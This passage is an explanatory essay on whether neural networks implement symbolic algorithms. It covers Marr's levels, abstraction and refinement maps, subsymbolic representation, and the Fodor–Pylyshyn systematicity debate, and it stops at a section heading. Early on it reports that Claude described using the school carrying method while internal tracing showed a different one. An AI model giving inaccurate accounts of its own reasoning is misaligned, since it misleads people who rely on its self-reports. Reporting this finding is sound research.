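# Implementation between algorithms, and whether neural networks implement symbolic algorithms

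## Algorithms, symbols and subsymbolic networks

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. In the usual sense, one algorithm implements another when it is a more detailed version of it that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about whether artificial neural networks, which underlie today's language models, implement symbolic algorithms. A symbolic algorithm works directly on items that stand for things, as long addition works on digits. A neural network works on large collections of numbers, which individually often don't stand for anything that anyone can name.

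Much of the dispute is about whether a trained network that adds numbers correctly is carrying out the addition procedure that schools teach. To add 36 and 59, a pupil first adds 6 and 9 to make 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to make 9, which gives 95. A network that outputs 95 may or may not have done this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what the company's researchers found when they traced this sum inside Claude, its language model. One path computed the rough size of the answer, a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asking a network how it added the numbers does not help much, since Claude described carrying the 1 when the researchers asked. Anthropic also warns that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, so the two paths may not be everything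 Claude used to get the answer.

### Functions, algorithms, programs and machines

A mathematical function specifies only which output goes with each input. Addition maps the pair (36, 59) to 95, whatever method is used to calculate it. An algorithm also specifies the steps. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes these steps as routine instructions that take no ingenuity to follow, and gives school arithmetic as the standard example. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one could add 36 and 59 in columns, count upward from 36 fifty-nine times, or add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. A program is an algorithm written in a language that some machine can run, so the same algorithm can be written as a program in Python or in C. The machine is the physical device that runs the program.

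To compare an algorithm with what happens inside a network, we need to specify the algorithm's intermediate states. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside networks, does this for two-digit addition. The units digits of the two numbers determine the units digit of the result and whether there is a carry. The tens digits and the carry then determine the tens digit of the result and whether there is a hundreds digit. A network that uses this school method should therefore contain something that functions as the carry. A lookup table of all ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100 would give the same answers without using a carry.

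Two procedures can also agree on most inputs and still compute different functions. Language models write the first digit of a sum before the rest, even though it can depend on carries from the digits to its right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence from three models that they guess whether a carry is coming by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry, so this rule gives 3 as the first digit. But 7 and 5 make 12, the carried 1 turns the 9 into a 10, and the right answer is 402. A network that followed this rule would get most sums right without computing addition, so it could not be implementing the school procedure, which gets all of them right.

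David Marr, who studied vision, gave cognitive science its usual way of keeping these things apart. Marr (1982) asked what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register and distinguished three levels:

- The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, and it adds because of what we expect from a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions together define addition.
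- The level of representation and algorithm covers how it does so. A register might use Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The two choices depend on each other, since a method that is easy with Arabic numerals can be very hard with Roman ones.
- The hardware level covers what physically carries out the steps. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors may follow the same algorithm.

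Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so settling one leaves a wide choice at the others. One of his examples is a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

The word "implementation" covers more than one relation in this scheme. In his table of the levels, Marr asks how one can implement the computational theory, and the answer is an algorithm, but he also labels the bottom level "hardware implementation". The abstract of an earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four levels instead of three and also describes algorithms as implementing a computation. An algorithm can thus implement a specification by producing the outputs it requires, and a machine can implement an algorithm by running it. In *On implementing a computation*,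 the philosopher David Chalmers (1994) analysed the relation between machine and algorithm, proposing that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. One algorithm can also implement another. For example, a child who works out each column by counting on her fingers still follows the school procedure, but in smaller steps.

The dispute about neural networks and symbols concerns the relation between two algorithms, and confusing this with other senses of implementation makes the dispute look easier to settle than it is. For instance, many psychologists hold Bayesian theories, on which people's conclusions match those that probability theory prescribes for their evidence. Some of these theories describe the hypotheses that people weigh as sentence-like structures, which can be mistaken for evidence of symbolic processing. Chalmers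 points out in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses* (2023) that Bayesian theories usually sit at Marr's computational level. Many algorithms would satisfy them, including ones that run in neural networks without operating on symbols.

### How a network computes

A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies an activation function f to the sum. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the unit's activation is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

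If the inputs are the ones digits of two numbers, both weights are 1, and f gives 1 when the sum is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, the unit computes the carry. For 6 and 9 the sum is 15 and the activation is 1. For 3 and 4 the sum is 7 and the activation is 0. Computing the carry requires a non-linear activation function, meaning one whose output does not simply grow in proportion to its input. With only linear functions, a stack of units could do no more than a single weighted sum, and no weighted sum stays at 0 up to 9 and then switches to 1. A full network has input units, output units and usually several layers of hidden units in between. Activation passes from layer to layer until the outputs have their values.

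An engineer could set the weights of this small unit by hand, but training sets the weights of a large network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the most widely used method, backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The trainer presents an example whose right output is known and compares the network's output with it. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network may give the right output for the examples, and often for new inputs too. Practical networks use smoother activation functions than the all-or-nothing one above, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next word, so its training includes sums only where they occur in writing.

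Training of this kind specifies which outputs a network should produce, but not the steps for producing them. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, which argues at length for neural networks as models of the mind, Smolensky (1988) compares the weights to the program of an ordinary computer. But nobody writes this program or chooses the hidden units' values during training, so one has to check afterwards whether a carry appears among those values.

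### Symbols and patterns

Symbolic and subsymbolic computation differ in how the items an algorithm manipulates relate to the things it represents. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, distinguishes computational tokens, the smallest items that a computation manipulates, from representations, the items that we interpret as standing for something. In a symbolic algorithm, the basic tokens are also the basic representations, whereas a subsymbolic computation operates on tokens that are at a lower level than its representations and do not individually stand for the things represented.

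Chalmers follows the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in using "symbol" for something that represents and is atomic, meaning that computation never operates on its internal parts. In the programming language LISP, for example, a programmer may combine the atoms ELEPHANT and CLYDE into larger expressions, such as a description of a circus. The internal form of an atomic symbol is arbitrary. The numeral 7 doesn't resemble the number seven, and long addition would work just as well with a different shape in its place, as long as everyone used the new shape consistently.

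A distributed representation is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many such patterns. The number seven can also be represented this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models, the best of which got 98.0% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. They found that the activations for a number a were well described by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair can be pictured as the position of a clock hand that takes T steps to go round. For seven, the nine quantities are roughly 7, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.90 and 0.43. A fixed matrix spreads them over the activations of a whole layer. On this account, a typical unit's activation is a weighted mixture of the nine, so the same unit helps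 to represent seven, eight and every other number in the range.

The pattern also has a structure that the numeral lacks. The clock with two steps records whether the number is odd or even, and the clock with ten steps records its last digit. To test whether the model used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of the models, GPT-J, a sum with the wrong first number and overwrote that number's activations with the fitted pattern for the right one. The model's score for the right answer rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the right number's original activations in full. This is good evidence that the model uses the structure for addition. On some other tasks, including integer division, the fit did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same activations, so the model probably uses more than these nine quantities to represent a number.

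Smolensky introduced the word "subsymbol" for the activity of a single unit in such a pattern. A subsymbolic model often uses many small numerical operations to do what a symbolic model does in one discrete operation, such as fetching an item from memory. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, contrast the many explicit rules of a typical symbolic program with the one or few mathematical rules that govern every unit of a network. The units differ only in their numerical settings.

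Chalmers (1992) rejects the objection that this definition makes every computer subsymbolic because the atom ELEPHANT is itself a pattern of bits in memory. He replies that the bits always move as a block. Any other string of bits could label the atom, and no single bit separately affects what the program does with elephants. In a distributed representation, each unit has its own effects downstream, so swapping the patterns for elephant and dog would badly disrupt the network's behaviour.

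From this he drew the stronger condition that a truly subsymbolic model must also be impossible to redescribe as symbolic computation at a higher level. If the definition includes this condition, no subsymbolic system can implement a symbolic algorithm, and the open question becomes whether trained networks are subsymbolic. In 2023 Chalmers defined subsymbolic computation only as computation among units below the level of representation. Under this weaker definition, showing that a subsymbolic network does not implement a symbolic algorithm requires evidence and argument.

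A neural network need not be subsymbolic on either definition. The carry unit described earlier is part of a neural network, and it represents something on its own. Researchers call a network localist when single units represent its concepts, and Chalmers classes such networks as symbolic. Nor does a subsymbolic model have to be physically neural, since people usually run these models as programs on ordinary digital computers. Eliasmith and Bechtel similarly reject equating the symbolic/subsymbolic distinction with the one between digital and analog machines, because almost all subsymbolic models use digital representations. A distributed representation can also keep its parts separate. Many language models represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of separate patterns, one for each word. Chalmers still counts the processing as subsymbolic, because each word is a pattern over units that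 often mean little individually.

### Why the answer matters

If networks implement symbolic algorithms, then symbolic theories explain what networks do, and studying the units and weights shows how they carry out those algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who see the brain this way implementational connectionists. Connectionism is the movement that tries to explain mental abilities with neural networks. If networks do not implement symbolic algorithms, symbolic theories may be at best approximate descriptions of them, and the exact explanation has to come from the level of the units. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn urged connectionists to accept the first view. In 2023, Chalmers denied that the most interesting networks implement symbolic algorithms.

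## What it takes for one algorithm to implement another

Chalmers's denial depends on what implementation is. The sense he treats as standard requires the implementing algorithm to be finer-grained than the one it implements and to match its input-output behaviour. His paper is a short commentary, and he doesn't explain what makes one algorithm a finer-grained version of another. Nobody needs an explanation in easy cases, such as a child adding on her fingers, but a network with thousands of units does require one. Computer scientists have worked on exact versions of the idea since about 1970, because they wanted to prove that complicated programs do what simpler ones would do.

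### Refining a procedure and its data

Suppose an algorithm multiplies two positive whole numbers by repeated addition. To compute 3 × 4, it sets a running total to 0 and adds 3 four times, so the total goes 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. It also has to count its additions to know when to stop, but the total determines that count, so we can ignore it. Now suppose a second algorithm can only add 1. It carries out each addition of 3 as three increments, so its total goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. This second algorithm, counting by ones, is repeated addition in smaller steps.

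Programmers often work from large steps to small ones. In *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1978, first published in 1971), Wirth treats programming as a sequence of decisions about how to break tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. In the multiplication example, the task "add 3" breaks into three "add 1" subtasks. The data could change too. If the finer algorithm stored its total in binary, three would be 011, and we would need a rule for reading such digits as the coarse algorithm's totals.

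Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, tried to make such rules explicit in a handwritten memo of 1970, part of which Kuper (2025) transcribes in *where simulation came from*. Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form because it is faster, but still think about it in its natural form. His example was a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another text, so that putting "bar" for each o in "foo" gives "fbarbar". The programmer thinks of an ideal program that works on strings, taking off the first character and then processing the rest, while the real program works on arrays of characters. Milner called this relation "simulation" and showed that if the real program simulates the ideal one, a proof that the ideal program always finishes with the right answer also holds for the real one.

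The mathematics for this predates Milner. Yodaiken (2026), in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, traces it to automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between states, and quotes Milner's acknowledgement that the concept was already in use there. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, cites Milner's work. A University of Washington course page, *Correctness of data structures*, credits the resulting proof method mainly to Hoare and illustrates it with pushing an item onto a stack, a pile that grows and shrinks at the top. If a program stores the stack in an array, one shows that it does so correctly by proving that pushing an item into the array, and then reading the array as a stack, gives the old stack with the new item on top.

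### The abstraction map

The rule that connects the two algorithms is an abstraction map. It assigns a state of the coarse algorithm to each state of the fine one. For counting by ones, the map rounds the total down to the nearest multiple of 3:

| Total when counting by ones | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in repeated addition | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

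For other inputs, the map rounds down to a multiple of whichever number the algorithm is adding.

We can now make Chalmers's conditions exact. Write α for the map, and write s → s′ when an algorithm can go from state s to state s′ in one step. A fine algorithm F implements a coarse algorithm C when some map α from the states of F to the states of C meets these conditions:

- **Start.** For every input, α(starting state of F) = starting state of C.
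- **Steps.** If s → s′ in F, then either α(s) → α(s′) in C or α(s) = α(s′).
- **Progress.** F does not run forever on an input for which C finishes.
- **Output.** If F stops in state s, then C stops in state α(s), and the two outputs are the same.

Each step of the fine algorithm either completes one step of the coarse algorithm or changes nothing at the coarse level. When counting by ones takes the total from 1 to 2, the coarse total stays at 0. When it takes the total from 2 to 3, the coarse total goes from 0 to 3, which is a permitted addition. Four of the twelve increments complete an addition, and the other eight leave the coarse total unchanged. Because a single increment can complete at most one addition, the fine algorithm cannot skip any of the coarse totals.

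The conditions closely follow those in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) for maps between specifications, which describe how a system may behave. A map must take each initial state to an initial state, and each permitted step to a permitted step or to no change. It must also preserve whatever an outside observer can see and any requirement that something eventually happens.

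*Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) uses a digital clock with tape over its minutes to explain why a step may change nothing. Without the tape, the clock shows both hours and minutes, and the hour stays the same in fifty-nine of every sixty steps. Tape doesn't change how the hour display behaves, so it would be wrong to describe the taped clock as one whose hour advances at every step. The description must also allow steps that leave the hour alone, which computer scientists call stuttering steps. A stopped clock would fit this description too, so Lamport adds the requirement that the clock keep advancing. The progress condition above does the same for algorithms.

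Lamport describes another clock, whose minutes and hour change at slightly different moments. It may show 7:00 on the way from 7:59 to 8:00, so 7:00 can mean seven o'clock or almost eight. Lamport adds a variable that is true while the clock is changing, which makes it possible to map the misleading 7:00 to 7:59. The same problem arises in binary addition. An algorithm that adds 1 to 011 (3) by changing one digit at a time, starting from the right, passes through 010 (2) and 000 (0) before it reaches 100 (4). The algorithm also has to keep track of which digit it is working on, and a map that uses this record can assign the total 3 to all the unfinished states. An abstraction map may therefore draw on the whole state of the fine algorithm. The part that looks most like the coarse total can be misleading on its own.

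### Right answers by other steps

Another way to compute 3 × 4 is to double 3 twice, so that the total goes 3, 6, 12. The output is the same as in repeated addition, but the total is never 9. A cleverer map would not help, because each doubling can complete at most one addition and repeated addition needs four. So doubling does not implement repeated addition, although the two compute the same function.

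This verdict depends on the sense of "implement". In Abadi and Lamport's sense, specification A implements specification B if B allows every externally visible behaviour that A allows. The report's opening review compares this to a client who orders a particular circuit and receives an epoxy brick with the right wires sticking out. The brick contains a different circuit, which is acceptable as long as the client can't detect the difference without breaking it open. If only the two inputs and the final answer are visible, doubling does implement repeated addition in this sense. Abadi and Lamport use the map to prove that visible behaviour matches. To get Chalmers's relation, we must also treat the running total, translated through the map, as visible.

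Chalmers calls his sense of "implement" standard, and computer scientists do use the word in roughly his way. For example, Birman and Joyner (1976), in *A Problem-Reduction Approach to Proving Simulation Between Programs*, describe the task of showing that a "specification" program and an "implementation" program are in some sense equivalent, and they take that sense from Milner's definition of simulation. Abadi and Lamport's weaker sense is also well established. Someone who says that a network implements an algorithm may mean only that the network's outputs are right, and Chalmers would not need to disagree.

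The two senses also differ over what we may add to the fine algorithm. Abadi and Lamport describe systems whose visible behaviour matches although no map exists between them. In one example, the coarse specification describes a three-bit clock that shows only its last bit, while the fine one just alternates between 0 and 1. No map exists because the last bit doesn't determine the other two. Abadi and Lamport solve this by giving the fine specification an extra variable that records its past without affecting what it does. They prove that, under three technical conditions, adding variables of this and related kinds always makes a map possible. Manolios later proved that, for a different form of simulation, a map always exists without such conditions.

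Adding variables is harmless if the purpose is to prove that a program's outputs are correct, but it would spoil a comparison between a network and the school method of addition. If nothing in the network's state corresponds to the carry, we could add a variable that records what the carry would have been, and a map would then exist. But the network would still have added the numbers without using that variable. For one algorithm to implement another, the map therefore has to work on states that the fine algorithm actually has.

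### Smaller steps with wrong answers

Finer-grained steps are not enough either. Suppose a programmer refines repeated addition by doing each addition in columns, but a bug makes the program drop the carry. For 3 × 4, the total correctly goes 0, 3, 6, 9. Then 9 + 3 gives 2 in the ones column and nothing in the tens column, so the program outputs 2 instead of 12. The program has the smaller steps that Chalmers asks for, but it does not implement repeated addition because its input-output behaviour is different.

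The abstraction map shows where the program goes wrong. If we read the digits in the usual way, the last addition takes the total from 9 to 2, which repeated addition does not permit. In this case, the wrong step causes the wrong output. The output can also be wrong when every increment matches, as it would be if a program counted correctly by ones to 12 but printed only the last digit.

On Chalmers's definition, which does not allow approximation, the faulty program is not an implementation, even though it gets some products right. One might still want to call it an approximate implementation. Approximation is a looser relation, and Smolensky uses it to relate symbolic theories to networks.

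### Direction, chains and several algorithms at once

Implementation is transitive, meaning that if F implements G and G implements H, then F implements H. This is because we can apply the map from F to G and then the map from G to H. For example, an algorithm that changes one binary digit at a time can implement counting by ones, which implements repeatedly adding 3. The combined map converts the binary digits to a whole number and then rounds it down to a multiple of 3. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) describes simulation as a quasi-ordering, which means that it is transitive and that every program simulates itself.

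When two algorithms differ in grain, only the finer one can implement the other. Repeated addition cannot implement counting by ones, because it has four steps and would need at least twelve. Abadi and Lamport give a similar example of two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One clock advances by one second per step and the other by ten. Rounding down to a multiple of ten seconds maps the one-second clock onto the ten-second clock, with nine stuttering steps for each step that changes the ten-second clock's state. There is no map in the opposite direction, because the ten-second clock can change its minute display every six steps, while the one-second clock must take fifty-nine hidden steps between changes. The visible displays behave identically, so each clock implements the other in Abadi and Lamport's sense, but only the one-second clock implements the other in the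 sense that requires a map.

Under this definition, repeated addition implements doubling when the task is to multiply by 4, but doubling does not implement repeated addition. For 3 × 4, we map the repeated-addition totals 0 and 3 to the doubling value 3, the totals 6 and 9 to 6, and 12 to 12. Adding 3 twice is then a slower way to double 6. Since a system that runs repeated addition can also implement doubling, claims that a system runs one algorithm "instead of" another need care.

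One fine algorithm can also implement several coarse ones that do not implement each other. We can compute 3 × 4 by adding the first number four times or by adding the second number three times. Counting by ones implements both methods, since we can round its total down to a multiple of 3 or to a multiple of 4. But neither method implements the other for all inputs. For 2 × 5, adding the first number takes five steps and adding the second takes two, so the second method has too few steps to match the first. For 5 × 2, the first method has too few steps to match the second. So there may be more than one correct answer to which algorithm a system is running, even after we decide how coarse the answer should be.

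Implementation becomes trivial when the algorithm is described very coarsely. Suppose an "algorithm" takes two numbers and gives their product in a single step. Anything that multiplies correctly implements it, because we can map every unfinished state to the start and every finished state to the end. If this one-step procedure counts as a symbolic algorithm, then any network that multiplies correctly implements one, and Chalmers's denial is false for an uninteresting reason. The dispute is worth having only about algorithms with intermediate states, such as a running total or a carry, that a system doesn't need in order to get the right answers.

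### Inputs, encodings and running time

Anyone who applies the definition must choose which inputs count. The program that drops the carry gets 23 of the 81 products of two numbers from 1 to 9 right, namely those below 10. If we consider only those inputs, it implements repeated addition. Some limit on the inputs is unavoidable, because every physical machine has finite memory, so any claim that a real system implements multiplication covers a limited range of numbers. Yodaiken quotes the computer scientists Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, who complained in 1959 that the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, was too general to be an accurate model of actual computers.

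The claim is weaker when it covers a narrower range of inputs. For 3 × 4 alone, any procedure that outputs 12 after at least four steps implements repeated addition, because we can line up its states with 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. A wider range makes it harder to find one simple rule for matching states that fits every run. But the conditions above do not require the rule to be simple, and philosophers have used contrived rules to argue that almost anything implements almost any computation. The conditions also cover only runs that nobody interferes with, while researchers who study networks often require the match to hold even when they change a value halfway through.

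We also have to choose how to encode the inputs and outputs. Abadi and Lamport ask whether a register that starts with the bits 1111100 satisfies a specification that requires the integer −3. The answer depends on the encoding. The bits stand for −3 in ones' complement, which forms a negative number by flipping every bit of the positive one. They stand for −4 in two's complement, which most computers use today, and for 124 as an ordinary binary numeral. The encoding also must not perform the computation itself. If we encoded the pair (3, 4) as "12", a program that copied its input to its output would appear to multiply.

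We also have to choose what counts as output. Yodaiken discusses a pair of machines from Milner's later work that have buttons, some of which are locked at any given time. Both machines permit the same complete sequences of presses. But after someone presses button a, one machine always unlocks b and c, while the other sometimes unlocks only c. If the output is the set of complete sequences, the machines behave alike, though anyone who pressed the buttons could eventually tell them apart. Milner concluded that automata theory needed a stronger notion of equality. Yodaiken replies that the theory was already adequate, because we can define each machine to output the list of unlocked buttons. On either view, the machines have the same input-output behaviour only if we leave that list out. We face the same choice with a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next word. To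 compare it with a procedure that outputs 95, we have to decide, for example, that its most probable answer is its output.

Running time makes almost no difference to implementation. Lamport's descriptions of clocks specify the order of the displayed numbers but not how long each one lasts. Because an implementation may add any finite number of stuttering steps, an algorithm that took a million steps for each addition would still implement repeated addition, as long as it finished. An implementation cannot, however, take fewer steps than the algorithm it implements. Yet running time is often the reason to prefer one algorithm to another. To multiply 3 by 1,048,576, one can double 3 twenty times or add 3 over a million times. To make implementation preserve speed, one can limit how many fine steps may go into one coarse step, but neither Chalmers's conditions nor the ones above include such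 a limit.

### When two descriptions give the same algorithm

So far we have compared descriptions of algorithms, but two descriptions may describe the same algorithm, just as two programs in different languages may. Milner proposed grouping two programs together if each simulates the other. Repeated addition with a decimal total and repeated addition with a binary total pass this test if each addition is a single step in both. Doubling and repeated addition fail it because only one can simulate the other. Milner's groups ignore how a program controls the order of its steps and how it presents its data, and he called them approximations to the algorithms that the programs express.

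There is still no agreed account of what it takes for one algorithm to implement another. Yiannis Moschovakis, a logician who has worked on the problem for decades, writes in *Elementary recursive algorithms* (2021) that mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists have no generally accepted precise definition of algorithms. Those who do define algorithms rigorously usually identify them with abstract machines. In *What Is an Algorithm?*, he argues that this conflicts with our intuitions, and proposes that algorithms are recursive definitions while machines model their implementations. A recursive definition shows how to compute something by referring back to a simpler case. For example, we could define multiplication by a × 1 = a and a × b = a + a × (b − 1), so 3 × 4 is 3 + 3 × 3, which is 3 + (3 + 3 × 2), and so on. The equations don't specify how to keep track of the additions that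 are still waiting. One machine might put them on a stack, and another might write out the whole expression at each stage. On Moschovakis's view, the equations would give the algorithm, and machines like these would model ways to implement it.

This view also requires an implementation to do more than get the same answers. In *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, Moschovakis writes that we would not call a step-by-step algorithm an implementation of a recursive program just because it computes the same function. He says that specifying which algorithms do qualify is important and difficult. Moschovakis and Paschalis (2008) offer a precise definition in *Elementary algorithms and their implementations*. It is part of a project to give algorithms a foundation in set theory, much like the definition of real numbers as certain sets of fractions.

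Others doubt that any such project can succeed. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no way of grouping equivalent programs captures what we mean by an algorithm. The philosopher Walter Dean has argued that identifying algorithms with mathematical objects does not fit how computer scientists analyse them and their running times. These doubts have some support, because one definition seems unlikely to suit a teacher, a programmer and an engineer. A teacher might say that adding 3 four times and adding 4 three times are the same algorithm, because both are repeated addition. A programmer who has to compute 2 × 1,000 might disagree, because one method takes a thousand additions and the other takes two. An engineer may care even less than the teacher about how a machine works inside. Edward Moore, whose early work on automata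 Yodaiken quotes, remarked that an engineer who finds no experiment to distinguish a design from a machine with fewer states might as well build the simpler machine.

Chalmers's definition can be applied without a general answer to this problem, but it requires a description of the algorithm's states and permitted steps. Whether a network implements the algorithm can depend on that description. For example, when pupils add, they finish the ones column before they start on the tens. A network that works on both columns at once does not implement the algorithm if this order is part of it, but might if the algorithm specifies only that the tens digit of the result depends on the two tens digits and the carry.

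## The charge that neural networks merely implement symbol systems

The best-known argument about networks and symbols covers all networks at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that a network either fails as a theory of human thought or merely implements a symbol system. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones.
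2. Systematic thought requires mental representations with meaningful parts, and mental operations that are sensitive to how the parts fit together.
3. A network without these features therefore cannot explain thought, while a network with them implements a symbol system.

The word "merely" adds that psychologists could then ignore the network, much as a programmer can ignore the physics of transistors.

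### From systematic thought to structured symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example is that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say the first but not the second, but no native speaker of English is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. If you can teach an animal to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, you can probably also teach it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

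An older argument for structured symbols started from the claim that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, did not accept that this ability was essential to human thinking. They pointed out that people cope badly with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to deny because it concerns short, ordinary thoughts.

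To explain it, Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement. The mind would then have a language of thought, a system of sentence-like mental representations. It would also have operations that apply to every representation of a given form. For example, one might take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complicated P and Q are. They call systems with both features "Classical".

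Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a small network in which one node stands for "A and B", another for "A" and a third for "B". Activity in the first node excites the other two, so the network draws the right inferences. But the node for "A and B" has no part that stands for A. Only its label has parts, and the label has no effect on the network. A network like this could infer P from "P and Q" but not from "P and Q and R", and they claim that no mind has such gaps. Connectionists could stipulate that a network with a node for one thought always has nodes for the related ones. But then they would have to explain why nature produces only such networks, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say the only known mechanism for this is Classical.

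### Whether the argument proves too much

The network in this example is localist, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that, if so, their argument rules out structured representations in every network. Yet everyone in the debate agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, and that a Turing machine can work with structured representations. Chalmers compares the argument to a scientist's proof that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions Earth, she answers that she has proved it for all the other planets. Any repair to the proof that exempts Earth may exempt other planets too.

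Fodor and Pylyshyn can defend themselves against this. By a "Connectionist" theory they mean one in which causal connections are the only basic relations among the things that represent. A network that implements a Turing machine also has symbols with parts, so at that level it is not Connectionist in their sense. Chalmers considers a similar reading, on which the argument is that no system can be systematic without Classical parts, and objects that this assumes what it should prove. His objection has some force, because Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim mainly on the grounds that no other explanation seemed available. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) defends the argument against Chalmers and several other critics, but concludes that it fails for a different reason.

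Chalmers also offered another explanation, based on the difference between localist and distributed representations. In a localist network, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" would switch on the same three units. A distributed representation can distinguish the two sentences by representing John differently when he loves and when he is loved. Smolensky's tensor products, for example, do this by combining the pattern for a word with a pattern for its role.

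Chalmers used a different method, with 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions. One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to recover the words from it. A second network learned from 75 pairs of these patterns to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the one for its passive version. It then got all the other 50 sentences right, and a network trained on the reverse task did equally well. A lookup table would not work on new sentences, so the network must have used their structure. It also never unpacked a sentence into its words, which a Classical system would have to do. Chalmers concluded that such a network in no sense implements a Classical algorithm.

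This is good evidence that operations can be sensitive to structure without working on separate symbols, but weaker evidence that the network implements no symbolic algorithm. The perfect score measures only outputs, and the values of the second network's hidden units might still correspond to separate words under some abstraction map. Chalmers also acknowledges that the training was unrealistic, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it was generally unclear whether this and similar networks met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

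Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that it isn't enough to build a systematic network. They argued that systematicity is a law of psychology, so a theory must explain why minds have to be systematic. A designer can wire a network to represent "the girl loves John" whenever it represents "John loves the girl", but could just as easily pair "John loves the girl" with a thought about the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He held that the relevant question is whether brains or networks that develop under normal conditions become systematic, and he conceded that connectionists did not yet have an account of development that showed this. Structured symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts one of the two sentences and rejects the other.

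### Whether the parts must appear separately

The written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John", but a representation can carry the same information without containing a symbol for John. For example, let 1 stand for John and 3 for the girl, and record "x loves y" as the number 2ˣ × 3ʸ. Then "John loves the girl" is 2 × 27 = 54, and "the girl loves John" is 8 × 3 = 24. Neither number contains the digits 1 or 3, but anyone who factorises it can tell who loves whom.

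The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that this difference separates Classical systems from connectionist ones. Classical systems place their parts side by side (concatenation), while networks can combine parts in other ways. Fodor and McLaughlin also said that one expression is a Classical part of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does, and that parts that don't occur cannot cause anything.

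Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) disagrees with both sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a language of thought by its structured representations and the operations sensitive to that structure. Aydede thinks it doesn't matter how a system achieves these. If a network like Chalmers's has both, it has a language of thought of a new and potentially exciting kind. Aydede claims only that nobody has shown such a network to be impossible, not that any existing network succeeds.

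Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper gives some support to each view. They write that in a Classical machine the expression "A and B" literally contains "A" as a part. But they also write that symbols adjacent in an expression don't have to be adjacent in the machine, and that an ordinary computer spreads them across its memory.

Aydede may be right that such a network has a language of thought, but it could still fail to implement a symbolic algorithm. Chalmers's second network operates on 13 activations at a time, and no word has its own unit among them. To show that the network implements a symbolic algorithm, one would have to specify the algorithm's states and steps and find an abstraction map. In their third step, Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that a network is an implementation from the kind of representations it has, without specifying the algorithm or finding such a map. Chalmers drew a similar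 distinction in 2023 between a representational language of thought and a computational one.

### Whether psychology could ignore the network

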